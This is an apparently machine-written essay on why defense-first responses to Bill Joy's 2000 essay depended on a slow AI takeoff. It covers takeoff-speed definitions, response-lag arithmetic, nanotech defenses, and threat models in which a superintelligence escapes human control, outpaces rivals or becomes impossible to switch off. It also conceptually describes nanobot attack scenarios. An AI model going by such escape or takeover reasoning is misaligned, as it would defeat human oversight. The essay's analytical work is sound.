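# How defense-first answers to AI depended on a slow, gradual takeoff

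## The 2000 dispute over dangerous technologies and the meaning of takeoff speed

The defense-first view of dangerous technology holds that society should build protections faster than a threat grows, rather than halt the research behind it. Two well-known statements of this view, both from 2000, replied to an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to give up dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). One reply came from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind and a forecaster of intelligent machines. The other came from Max More, a philosopher and co-founder of the Extropy Institute, a think tank that favored using technology to enhance people.

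Kurzweil and More could sketch defenses against engineered germs and tiny machines. For AI more intelligent than people, they relied mostly on people merging with the machines and society adjusting step by step, which takes time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later disagreed about how much time there would be, and debated the question at length in 2008. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected self-improving AI to quickly move beyond human control, while Hanson, an economist, expected the change to spread across the whole economy.

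### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) feared something different from each field. With genetic engineering, he worried specifically that someone could build a plague. He had in mind a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills widely but selectively.

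Nanotechnology means building things molecule by molecule. Eric Drexler, who popularized the field, had imagined "assemblers" that could make almost any product cheaply. He had also warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Joy added that a simple laboratory accident could set off such a spread.

Joy's fear about robotics was that machines would replace humans. He expected that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to make an intelligent robot possible. He thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. Humans might lose to such a species in economic competition, as the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted. Or they might become so dependent on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy took this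 second scenario, with some discomfort, from the manifesto of the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski.

Joy worried most about self-replication, a property he found in all three fields. One robot or microbe can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also thought the barriers that had kept older weapons in the hands of states were falling. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but GNR weapons would require mainly knowledge, which companies were producing for profit. A small group or even one person might then do as much damage as only governments could before.

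Joy considered and rejected defenses, including Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that nothing could stop such a shield from attacking the biosphere itself. He also claimed more broadly that GNR technologies were too powerful for anyone to shield against "in the time frame of interest". He gave rough dates for the threats, with the breakthrough to assemblers likely within 20 years and an intelligent robot possible by 2030. But he didn't estimate how long a shield would take to build, so his claim was more an assertion than an argument. It did address the right question, which was whether defenses could be built before the threats arrived.

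The remaining option was relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 and 1993 conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that compliance would be harder to verify this time, because GNR research does not divide neatly into military and commercial work. Verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrecy, and scientists willing to report violations.

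People already disagreed about the pace of change before Joy published. Joy had taken his fears to Danny Hillis, a designer of parallel supercomputers. Hillis, talking about humans merging with robots, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy wrote that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication "could come suddenly", since the last step in proving a technology need not be large and hard. Neither man offered much support for his view. Hillis was making a remark over dinner, and Joy relied on an analogy with the surprise of the first cloned mammal.

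### Broad and fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, and Joy quotes him as giving humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through." They disagreed about what Kurzweil called the granularity of relinquishment, meaning how broadly to give up dangerous technologies.

Broad relinquishment means giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that the long trend toward smaller devices led to nanotechnology, and that many separate projects were pursuing it, so there was no central effort to shut down. A ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. It would also deprive cancer patients and others of treatments the research might produce. Joy's wording is sometimes narrower than the position Kurzweil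 attacked, as when he writes of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies". But he never said where relinquishment should stop, and the sweeping inspection regime he described suggests much more than a ban on a few designs.

Fine-grained relinquishment means giving up particular designs or uses while the field continues. Kurzweil's examples came from nanotechnology. Drexler's Foresight Institute had proposed that researchers forgo any physical device able to replicate in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a device must fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, which can withhold them. Kurzweil wanted regulators, police surveillance and technical "immune" responses alongside such rules, on the model of the defenses that had developed against computer viruses.

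More's reply, the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), was harsher. He called global relinquishment unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to it, and unethical, because billions were suffering from problems the technologies might solve. He also saw a weakness in the fine-grained version, because reckless or hostile developers would ignore it. He therefore concluded that open societies should speed up, so that they would hold the most advanced knowledge and could develop protections before an attack or accident came from elsewhere. This policy works only if they can develop those protections in time.

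Both of Kurzweil's examples remove a device's ability to copy itself freely but leave it otherwise useful. Neither he nor More offered a similar restriction for superintelligent AI, whose dangerous property is the intelligence that people want to buy. More called for preventative measures against rogue AI but described none, and otherwise urged people to absorb machine intelligence as it advanced.

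### Good's explosion and Vinge's abrupt change

The idea that machines might surpass people is much older than this dispute. In a timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

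Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

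Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument does not establish how much better the next one will be, or whether designing it will take a week or a decade.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once such intelligence drove progress, that progress would include creating even more intelligent entities in even less time. The old rules might cease to apply, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The trigger might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters, and Vinge asked what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterward.

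Vinge argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would widen the gap again. The analogy is a reason to expect faster progress after the change, but a much weaker reason to expect the change itself to take only days. Like Kurzweil, Vinge also thought bans were hopeless, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage that someone will want.

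In notes for a 2005 lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge later distinguished two kinds of transition by how long they take. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may even dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and arrives without obvious warning. (Later writers use the terms more loosely, so that a soft takeoff may last decades and a hard one months.) He listed books by Kurzweil and Moravec as examples of the soft kind, and he saw many reasons for hope in that case. He compared a hard takeoff to an earthquake or avalanche and thought people might well be unable to plan for it at all. Vinge shared Kurzweil's view of bans and much of his optimism, but he made that optimism depend on how long the transition lasted.

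### What "takeoff speed" can mean

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who argue about its speed may be arguing about how long it takes, whether it comes in sudden jumps, or whether it happens inside one project or across many. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

Takeoff speed can be measured in calendar time. According to Matthew Barnett's survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. By that scale, Vinge's soft takeoff of several years is moderate. Expectations have since shortened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra describes a current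 "slow" view on which the world goes from automated science to something unrecognizable within years. When a takeoff starts and finishes also depends on what one measures. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly the world feels their impact. If abilities improve faster than their impact is felt, people outside the laboratories may start responding late.

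Barnett borrows a measure of discontinuity from the researcher Katja Grace. A technology makes a discontinuous jump when one advance pushes progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect, and the size of the jump is measured in years of ordinary progress. A continuous takeoff stays roughly on the trend set by past progress, but it can still be fast. Kurzweil forecast smooth progress, and he expected the twenty-first century to bring as much technological change as 20,000 years at the existing rate.

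Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where takeoff would happen. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away from the rest of the world, while Hanson thought it unlikely that any project, or small group of projects, would get so far ahead. Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in size within months, and Barnett warns against reading his position as a prediction of slow change. In Hanson's scenario, power would stay spread out, but everyone would still have to move very quickly.

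Smooth growth in a dangerous capability may not help a defender much. Suppose the capability doubles every *d* years, with no jumps, and people need *L* years, say two, to go from noticing a threat to having a working defense. By the time the defense is ready, the capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Doubling time | Growth during a two-year response |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.4 times |
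| 2 years | 2 times |
| 6 months | 16 times |
| 3 months | 256 times |

Every row describes the same kind of curve, and someone plotting it could forecast next year's value by extending the line with a ruler. In the top row, the defense faces roughly the threat it was built for, while in the bottom row it faces one 256 times beyond anything its builders could test it against. Conversely, a capability that stands still for ten years and then doubles overnight grows abruptly, but people have a decade to deal with each jump.

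Smoothness has some value because it lets defenders see a threat coming and start early. They may also use the improving technology to shorten their response, and if *L* falls as fast as *d*, they are no further behind than before. But defenders who can forecast how capable a system will be still have to design a defense against it.

The same confusion persists in current debates. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth". It suggests that a smooth takeoff may arrive sooner, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. One commenter imagines that superintelligence needs only about three times as much computation as the first AI able to transform the world. In that case, steady growth in computing could take developers from that first AI to superintelligence in a year,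 without a sudden jump.

For AI, the defense-first reply of 2000 needed a takeoff that was slow relative to human response, though not necessarily slow in absolute terms or smooth. People needed time to notice each stage, build or adopt a defense, and get it working before the next stage made it useless. They would also have needed time to join their own minds to the machines at each stage. The claim that the reply needed a slow takeoff would fail if someone could show a defense that works against systems far more capable than any its builders have encountered, or a way for people to keep up with machines whose abilities double every few months.

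## Kurzweil's case for defense, and the exception he made for AI

Kurzweil made his fullest case for defense in *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR*, a chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His disagreement with Joy had narrowed by then. Joy had told him by e-mail that he never meant to call for broad relinquishment, and suggested a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology as an example of what he wanted instead. Kurzweil found this reasonable, except that he thought people would eventually need self-replicating machines to fight others and to explore other planetary systems.

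### Why a ban would hurt defenders most

Kurzweil expected responsible researchers to build the defenses, but they are also the people most likely to obey a ban. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Merkle and Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, reduced the argument to two premises, that attempts to block the research will fail and that they will slow responsible groups more than anyone else. The Foresight Institute added in its 2004 guidelines that even a 99.99 percent effective ban could leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it.

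Kurzweil argued in 2000 that there was no central effort that anyone could shut down. In 2005 he added that dangerous capabilities would come from hundreds of small advances, each harmless in itself, so only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop them all.

The evidence that bans fail is thin. Freitas and Merkle quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British act against private experiments with explosives and rocketry for German missiles hitting London "rather than the other way around." One law passed some seventy years earlier seems unlikely to explain that. The premise about responsible groups is more convincing, but a ban that some people evaded could still help if it slowed attackers more than defenders.

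Supporters of defense sometimes also wanted bans, to gain time. Kurzweil approved of targeted, temporary moratoriums like the one on gene splicing in the 1970s, which lasted ten months while biologists agreed on safety rules. He doubted that nanotechnology would need one. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, and for a long research program on defenses against them.

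### The computer-virus precedent

Kurzweil's main evidence that defenders can keep up was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, some people feared that they would eventually destroy the networks they infected. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil put the actual damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and communication links. He gave no source for the figure, and in the 2005 chapter he wrote only "a small fraction." Programmers had built the protection without an overall design, by responding to one virus after another and working out rules of thumb for spotting new ones early. They did so in an almost unregulated industry, where anyone could study the problem.

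Computer viruses rarely kill people, and Kurzweil thought this difference from engineered germs strengthened his case for defense. He argued that people release computer viruses more readily because they expect no one to die, and that society responds less forcefully for the same reason. He expected fewer people to release something lethal, and society to respond far more seriously if they did.

The point about motives is fair, but antivirus programmers have another advantage because they can respond after the first attack. A new virus damages some machines, someone analyzes it, and the other machines get protection. Kurzweil himself wrote that people cannot rely on trial and error against threats to human survival. So the antivirus precedent is decent evidence that defenders can catch up, but much weaker evidence that they can be ready before the first attack. It also dates from before attackers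 had AI to help them.

### Barriers to replication and how to defeat them

For nanotechnology, Kurzweil wanted barriers built into the machines as well as a defense against any that got loose. The most fully developed barrier was Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to the machines that do the building. These machines follow each instruction as it arrives and never hold the whole plan. Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because the machines cannot function on their own.

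The Foresight guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, added further barriers. A replicator should depend on something its operators must supply, such as a material or energy source absent from nature. Its instructions should be encoded so that any copying error destroys them, which prevents the replicator from evolving. Where possible, developers should share the ability to build replicators only with people who accept the guidelines.

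Kurzweil thought these rules would probably prevent accidents, but he doubted they would stop a determined attacker. He gave the example of the broadcast architecture, in which each machine must fetch new codes before it can copy itself. An attacker could alter the machine to keep its codes and pass them on. If designers gave it too little memory to hold a full set, the attacker could add memory. Designers might encrypt the codes and make them expire, but people had easily defeated similar protections on music files. Each protection would work only up to some level of sophistication, so Kurzweil wanted society to keep its defenses "one or more steps ahead of the destructive technologies."

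He added in parentheses that defenders might be "no more than a quick step behind." That is a large concession, because the more harm a threat can do before defenders catch up, the faster they must respond.

Kurzweil proposed a nanotechnology immune system, much like the shield Joy had rejected, to stop machines that got loose. Tiny sentinels would look for rogue replicators, and defensive machines would then multiply to destroy them. Joy had objected that the shield might turn on the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, yet people would not last more than a few weeks without it. The comparison shows that a dangerous defense can be worth having. But natural immune defenses developed over millions of years of evolution, as Jacobstein (2006) points out in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, and engineers would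 have far less time to get theirs right.

### Where time enters the defense cycle

Antivirus-style defense is a cycle in which a threat appears, someone detects it, someone finds an answer, and the answer spreads to wherever people need it. Every step after the first takes time, and the threat may be growing throughout.

Technology can make detection much faster. Kurzweil's example was SARS, a respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. By his count, researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak, compared with 15 years for HIV. The sequencing quickly led to a test for carriers, which health workers used alongside old methods such as quarantine and face masks.

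But against something that grows exponentially, better detection may gain little time. Freitas imagined "gray dust," airborne machines that use sunlight for power and build copies of themselves from carbon in the air until they darken the sky. In his calculation, the machines take about 46 minutes to replicate, and the descendants of a single one block the sun in two days. If instruments first detect the dust at 1 percent of that level, about three and a half hours remain. Freitas suggested that better dust monitors might detect it at less than a hundred-millionth of the final mass. By his formula, making the instruments a million times more sensitive would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

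Kurzweil complained that new health technologies took five to ten years to win approval in the United States, and that the rules slowed the people developing treatments without slowing a bioterrorist. "It is quite clearly a race," he wrote. He wanted faster approval and tens of billions of dollars a year for defensive technologies. He also wanted drugs that work against many viruses, because there would be no time to develop a treatment for each new one. Researchers could do much of the work on such drugs before anyone knew what the threat was.

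The defense must then reach every place the threat has reached. Freitas proposed to clear the gray dust with a worldwide net of tiny robots, launched from a million sites, or roughly one per town. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, longer than the three and a half hours of warning, though he thought other designs might do it in 15 minutes. He also thought the defenders could catch up even after the sky went dark, because the dust would have blocked its own sunlight and could no longer grow exponentially. The slower defense therefore depends on the threat reaching a physical limit. With either design, people would have to build the robots and put them in position beforehand.

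### The ninety-minute attack

Kurzweil knew that some attacks would leave no time for a response. He calculated that a rogue nanobot (a robot the size of a molecule or a little larger) might need 130 doublings to consume all the living matter on Earth, or roughly three and a half hours at about 100 seconds per doubling. But nanobots cannot travel quickly, so an attack from one place would take weeks to circle the globe, and people would have warning.

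An attacker could avoid this problem by first spreading the nanobots across the world while they used only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, too few for anyone to notice easily. Then they would all start multiplying where they were. About fifty doublings, taking around ninety minutes, would complete the attack.

Kurzweil ended the chapter with an imaginary conversation in which Molly asks how anyone could survive this. He replies that "we can't wait until the beginning of a ninety-minute cycle of destruction" to start thinking about an immune system. Even the ninety-minute figure is misleading, because most of the damage would come at the end. Doubling every 100 seconds, the nanobots would have consumed less than 2 percent of their target with ten minutes left.

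So the immune system would already have to be in place, and it would probably need to replicate. Freitas preferred factories that could make defenders without copying themselves. Kurzweil thought these factories would work for a while, but that the defenders would eventually have to replicate on the spot to keep up.

Charles Darwin, another character in the conversation, points out that filling the environment with protective nanobots looks exactly like the first phase of the attack. A hacker might also turn the protectors into attackers. Kurzweil offers no real solution, saying only that software security will be critical. In a talk the following year, Kurzweil (2006) asked "But how can you tell?" about the protective system, raising the same worry.

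Building defenses early is also hard because people may not know what to build. In 2005, Kurzweil thought it was premature to develop specific defenses against nanotechnology, since researchers had only a general idea of the threat. He expected the world to need them by the late 2010s. Defenders would therefore have to wait until they understood the danger, then finish before it arrived. The faster a technology develops, the less time they have to do this.

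### When a defender can keep up

A simple example, not Kurzweil's own, shows when a defender can keep up. If a threat doubles every *D* months and a working defense arrives *L* months after the threat appears, then, as before, the threat grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during that response lag.

If the lag is 24 months, a threat that doubles in capability every 12 months becomes 4 times as capable in that time, while one that doubles every month becomes about 16.8 million times as capable.

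This assumes that the defenders design for the original threat and learn nothing along the way. If the defense also improves while people are building it, doubling every *E* months, the threat outgrows it by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D* − *L*/*E*). When *E* equals *D*, the two cancel out, however fast both are growing. What decides the race is therefore the speed of the threat relative to the defense. But the faster both are growing, the more it costs a defender to be slightly slower, or to improve only half as fast as in this table:

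| Threat doubles every | Growth of the threat in 24 months | Gap if the defense takes twice as long to double |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | About 16.8 million times | 4,096 times |

Kurzweil expected defenses to improve along with threats, since both would use the same technology. This is plausible for antivirus software, because defenders can use the attackers' tools and send updates over the same networks. It is less plausible when a defense depends on clinical trials, new laws or agreements between governments. Better technology can speed up some of this work, but people still have to make the decisions.

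### Why strong AI was different

In Kurzweil's plan, each new technology would protect people from the one before it. He expected nanobots to end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s, and strong AI to end the danger from nanobots later. By his account, college laboratories had been able to make extremely dangerous pathogens since the 1980s, so people would have lived with that danger for about forty years before nanobots ended it. As of late 2026, the virus-fighting nanobots do not exist.

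There was no later technology to protect people from strong AI. In the 2006 talk, Kurzweil said that as a general rule "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge," and asked what could protect people from a rogue intelligence greater than their own. The broadcast architecture would not help, because it works only on machines too unintelligent to get around it. In the 2005 chapter, he concluded that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area," because a greater intelligence will always get past the measures of a lesser one.

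Kurzweil's "always" is too strong, because intelligence alone does not let a system guess a long random password or act from inside a sealed computer. But people who build a superintelligent AI will want to use it, and an AI in use can influence the people and machines around it. Kurzweil expected AI to be present throughout the economy and even inside human bodies, where sealing it off would be impossible.

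The exception also weakens his case on nanotechnology, because people cannot rely on defenses run by an AI if they cannot rely on the AI itself. In the imaginary conversation, Kurzweil says that strong AI will help to keep defenses ahead of malicious nanobots. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, replies, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil agrees.

### What Kurzweil offered for AI

The chapter ends its main argument with a program for defending against GNR, including random blood testing to find new pathogens, a stronger World Health Organization, and better tools for police and intelligence agencies. Kurzweil also wanted more research on defenses against AI as strong AI came closer. Yet he wrote that all these measures would be inadequate against a dangerous AI.

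Kurzweil's main strategy was to make it more likely that future AI would share the values of "liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity." He thought the best way to do this was to encourage those values in society now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he admitted, adding that the strategy was "certainly not foolproof." He had some hope that AI would take on human values because, as part of human civilization, it "will be us."

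He also thought that in an open economy, AI would improve in small steps, each of which customers would have to accept. He believed this would do more than secret government programs could to give AI widely shared values.

Customers can reject a product that works badly, but they are much less able to judge how a system that serves them well today would behave with far more power. Rejection also helps only if people discover the problem while they can still withdraw the product. Kurzweil cited the opposing view, Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must "get it right the first time." In 2006 he accepted that self-improvement "could ultimately be very rapid." Market testing fails if each new step arrives before customers can react to the last one.

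Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Kurzweil's case for defense applied to AI too. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, he proposed building AIs that comply with regulation and using them to find and eliminate those that do not. He thought this would be very difficult but necessary, like the defenses Kurzweil wanted against germs and nanobots.

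Hibbard's proposal fits Kurzweil's rule, since the defenders could be as intelligent as the attackers. They might also improve at the same rate, which would make the response lag matter much less. But someone would first have to build an AI that reliably complies, and Kurzweil thought that problem had no technical solution. The compliant AIs would also have to remain nearly as capable as the most advanced system in the world. If one project got far ahead with an AI that did not comply, the compliant AIs might be unable to stop it.

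Nearly two decades later, in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) could cite more technical work, including research on getting an AI to reveal all the relevant information it has. But he still expected that people would be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explained them. He repeated the point about market acceptance, now calling it "one hopeful argument," and wrote that the most important way to keep AI safe was to protect and improve human governance and social institutions. He thought early regulations would inevitably contain mistakes, and that the key question was "how quickly policymakers can learn and adapt."

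## Merger and gradual integration as the answer to superintelligence

Several of Joy's critics gave answers to superintelligence that take time to work. More and Kurzweil mainly proposed merger, reasoning that if people cannot control a greater intelligence from outside, they might avoid the problem by becoming part of it. Kurzweil also expected AI to take on human values as it grew within the economy. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid relied on society to steer the technology as it developed.

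### Absorbing the machines

In the Extropy Institute's reply to Joy, More complained that Joy had considered only the future Moravec described, in which superintelligent machines first serve people and then leave them behind. He thought Kurzweil's future was more likely, in which people gradually add computers and robotics to themselves until they are superintelligent too.

More based his policy for machine intelligence on a change in business strategy. He wrote that dominant companies used to suppress inventions that threatened them, but that Cisco and Microsoft had learned to "embrace and extend" them instead, and he argued that humanity should do the same with machine intelligence. The more "quickly and continuously" people absorbed advances in computing, he wrote, the easier it would be and the lower the risk of a runaway. People would do this partly by connecting devices to their bodies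 and partly by integrating the new systems into their organizations. He argued that this would prevent a division into us and them, because the machines would "become part of us."

The business comparison works only while the acquiring company is stronger than the one it acquires. Cisco could not have absorbed a rival that doubled in size during negotiations. People might manage to absorb machines slightly more capable than themselves, one improvement at a time, but More did not estimate how fast people could do this or how fast the machines would improve.

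### Singularity as a surge

Two years later, More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, discussed what the transition to superhuman intelligence would be like. More thought people used the word "Singularity" for three different things:

- A prediction horizon, or "wall," is a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future.
- An AI-Singularity, which More associated with Moravec, is a runaway in which superintelligence follows human-level AI immediately and humans have no guaranteed place.
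- A surge is rapid change without a break, in which people become more than human in stages, perhaps gaining much longer lives before they gain much greater intelligence.

More expected a surge, and his best guess was that it would come around the middle of the century. He granted that a single runaway AI was "entirely possible," but thought superintelligence more likely to come from networks of computers and their users, or from increasingly close connections between people and computers. He called this assessment tentative and gave little argument against the single-AI scenario in particular. He also worried that people who expected a sudden Singularity would treat it as a kind of religious salvation and stop taking responsibility for the future. That worry may be a good reason to dislike the idea, but it isn't evidence that a sudden Singularity won't happen.

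Max More expected the surge to be extremely fast by historical standards, and Kurzweil thought the period of growing intimacy between people and machines would be "relatively brief." Kurzweil argued that people would enhance themselves, and so could follow changes that would baffle anyone today. He wrote that at any point the changes would make sense to someone, though that someone "may be a superintelligence on the cutting edge of the Singularity."

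In More's surge, people can be at different stages at the same time, so the division he wanted to avoid could return as one between enhanced and unenhanced people. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil answered a similar worry by saying that new technologies soon become cheap. He estimated that an information technology took about ten years to go from expensive and unreliable to cheap and good, and he expected this delay to fall to five years by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

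Kurzweil also believed that machine intelligence was doubling in capability every year. Together, these figures imply that someone who waited for the cheap version would be behind the first buyers by a factor of about a thousand in 2005, but only four to eight in 2025. In this calculation, the gap shrinks because adoption speeds up while the doubling time stays at a year. If AI also starts to improve faster, the gap can grow again.

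### "It will be us"

Kurzweil's hope that AI would share human values "because it will be us" depends on who counts as "us."

"Us" could mean people who have joined their minds to machines, or it could mean anything that human civilization produces. Kurzweil wrote in the same book that he counted machine intelligence derived from that civilization as human. In this broad sense, the claim is true of every AI people build, including one that kills them all, so it gives no assurance of safety. In the narrow sense, it gives some assurance, provided that people have merged with the most capable systems.

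Even a merged person might not stay in charge for long. Kurzweil described biological intelligence as essentially fixed, and expected the machine part of human intelligence to predominate by the 2030s. If the two parts start out equal and the machine part doubles every year, the biological part is about 0.1% of the whole after ten years and about one part in a million after twenty. Whether the person's values survive then depends on whether the machine part shares them, which is the problem merger was supposed to solve. In his exchange with More, Kurzweil said that the world after the Singularity could still be human and have our better values, but added, "At least that is what we need to strive for."

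Merging slowly would help because someone who adds a little machine intelligence at a time, and finds that it is changing what they want, can still object and have it removed. They may never get that chance if they become a thousand times more intelligent in a week.

### Society as a brake

Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that Joy could see the technology but not the governments, courts, markets and protest movements around it. They thought technology and society evolve together, each driving and restraining the other. Futurists miss this, they wrote, because they tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," as if every step after the first were trivial.

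Brown and Duguid's best example was nuclear power. The longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), recounts a physicist's 1940 prediction that uranium would heat and light homes and that a power plant the size of a typewriter would run a car. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because technical problems, protests and regulation had got in the way.

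Genetically modified crops ran into trouble much faster. They had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but companies soon faced boycotts, lawsuits and new regulations. StarLink, a modified corn, earned its maker less than $1 million in licensing, while dealing with contamination from it was costing hundreds of millions.

These cases are good evidence that society can slow a technology, at least when it depends on large plants or open fields that opponents can find. They are weaker evidence about software that a company can improve in private and customers are eager to use. Brown and Duguid observed that computers took several decades to move from the laboratory to the home. They also defended institutions that cause delay, "particularly when speed is part of the problem."

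A footnote cites the opposite view, suggested by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, that technology was "erupting" while society fell behind. Brown and Duguid objected that this assumes technology develops independently of society. But Engelbart's claim doesn't need that assumption, because two things can influence each other and still change at very different speeds.

Brown and Duguid mostly argued that the danger from AI was remote. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They also cited a robotics conference at MIT in 2000, where experts rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five. This part of their reply is out of date. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil could point to AI that wrote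 essays, passed bar exams and turned plain instructions into computer code.

Kurzweil did not believe that objections could slow new technology. He compared them to stones in a stream, which the water flows around, and thought the controversy over stem cells had sped up work on alternatives. If he was right, society cannot slow the transition, so any slowness has to come from the technology itself.

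Integration can also weaken society's controls over AI, because the more deeply people build AI into their lives, the more harm they would suffer by turning it off. Brown and Duguid noted that people can defend computers against viruses by disconnecting them or shutting them down. But Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that civilization would grind to a halt if all the intelligent software in the world stopped working.

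### What integration requires of speed

Merger and gradual integration place three separate requirements on the speed of AI progress, and meeting one of them does not guarantee the others.

**Augmentation must keep up with stand-alone AI**, or people will face a separate superintelligence while they are still ordinary humans. In an interview quoted in *Yudkowsky disagreement with Kurzweil* (2016), Yudkowsky doubted that merging would produce the first superhuman minds. He compared it to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which engineers couldn't attempt until a century after they had cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. The analogy proves little by itself, but there is a good reason behind it. Engineers building a stand-alone AI don't have to make it work with a living brain, as they would if they were augmenting a person.

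The brain may also slow the combination down. By Kurzweil's figures, neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and computers at several billion. If the biological part has to approve every important decision, a merged mind will act more slowly than an AI that needs no human approval. Dropping that requirement would give up the control that merging was supposed to preserve.

**People must be able to see and judge each step before the next one arrives.** Kurzweil thought the market would provide this judgment, since people discard many technologies for each one they adopt. He expected to reach the Singularity through "a great many small steps, each seemingly benign and modest in scope." Elsewhere he argued that because the small steps look harmless, nobody could ban dangerous technology without stopping nearly everything. The same point counts against his market test, because customers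 have no reason to reject a step that looks benign. They would need to judge the combined effect of many steps, which takes longer to appear.

A gradual takeoff would give them some of this time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow scenario in which people can test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond, and get governments involved. If growth is too fast, a newer AI will already be running the things people care about while they are still evaluating the old one.

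**The defense works only if no single system gets far ahead of the rest.** Kurzweil's hope that AI would reflect widely shared values depended on AI coming from many different projects. In his 2005 questions and answers, an imaginary questioner asked what would protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil replied that it "would have to be a yet more intelligent AI." The questioner compared this to the story of a world resting on an endless stack of turtles. Kurzweil answered that the more intelligent civilization prevails, which is reassuring only if the most intelligent system is on our side.

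If AI systems double in capability every year, a project with a six-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. Rivals that could together restrain the leader in the first case might be unable to in the second. Competition also has a drawback. Astral Codex Ten notes that when many actors shape the outcome, there is "no real locus of control." Everyone may then want to slow down without anyone being able to arrange it.

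Some of these requirements could be met while others fail. The whole economy could speed up together, so that no project gets far ahead but nobody has time to merge or to judge what is happening. Or a single company could advance slowly, in full view, and still end up with a system that no rival can match. Competition among many AI companies is therefore some reason to expect that no single system will get far ahead, but it is weak evidence about whether people can keep up.

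### Shoppers, scientists and runaway AI

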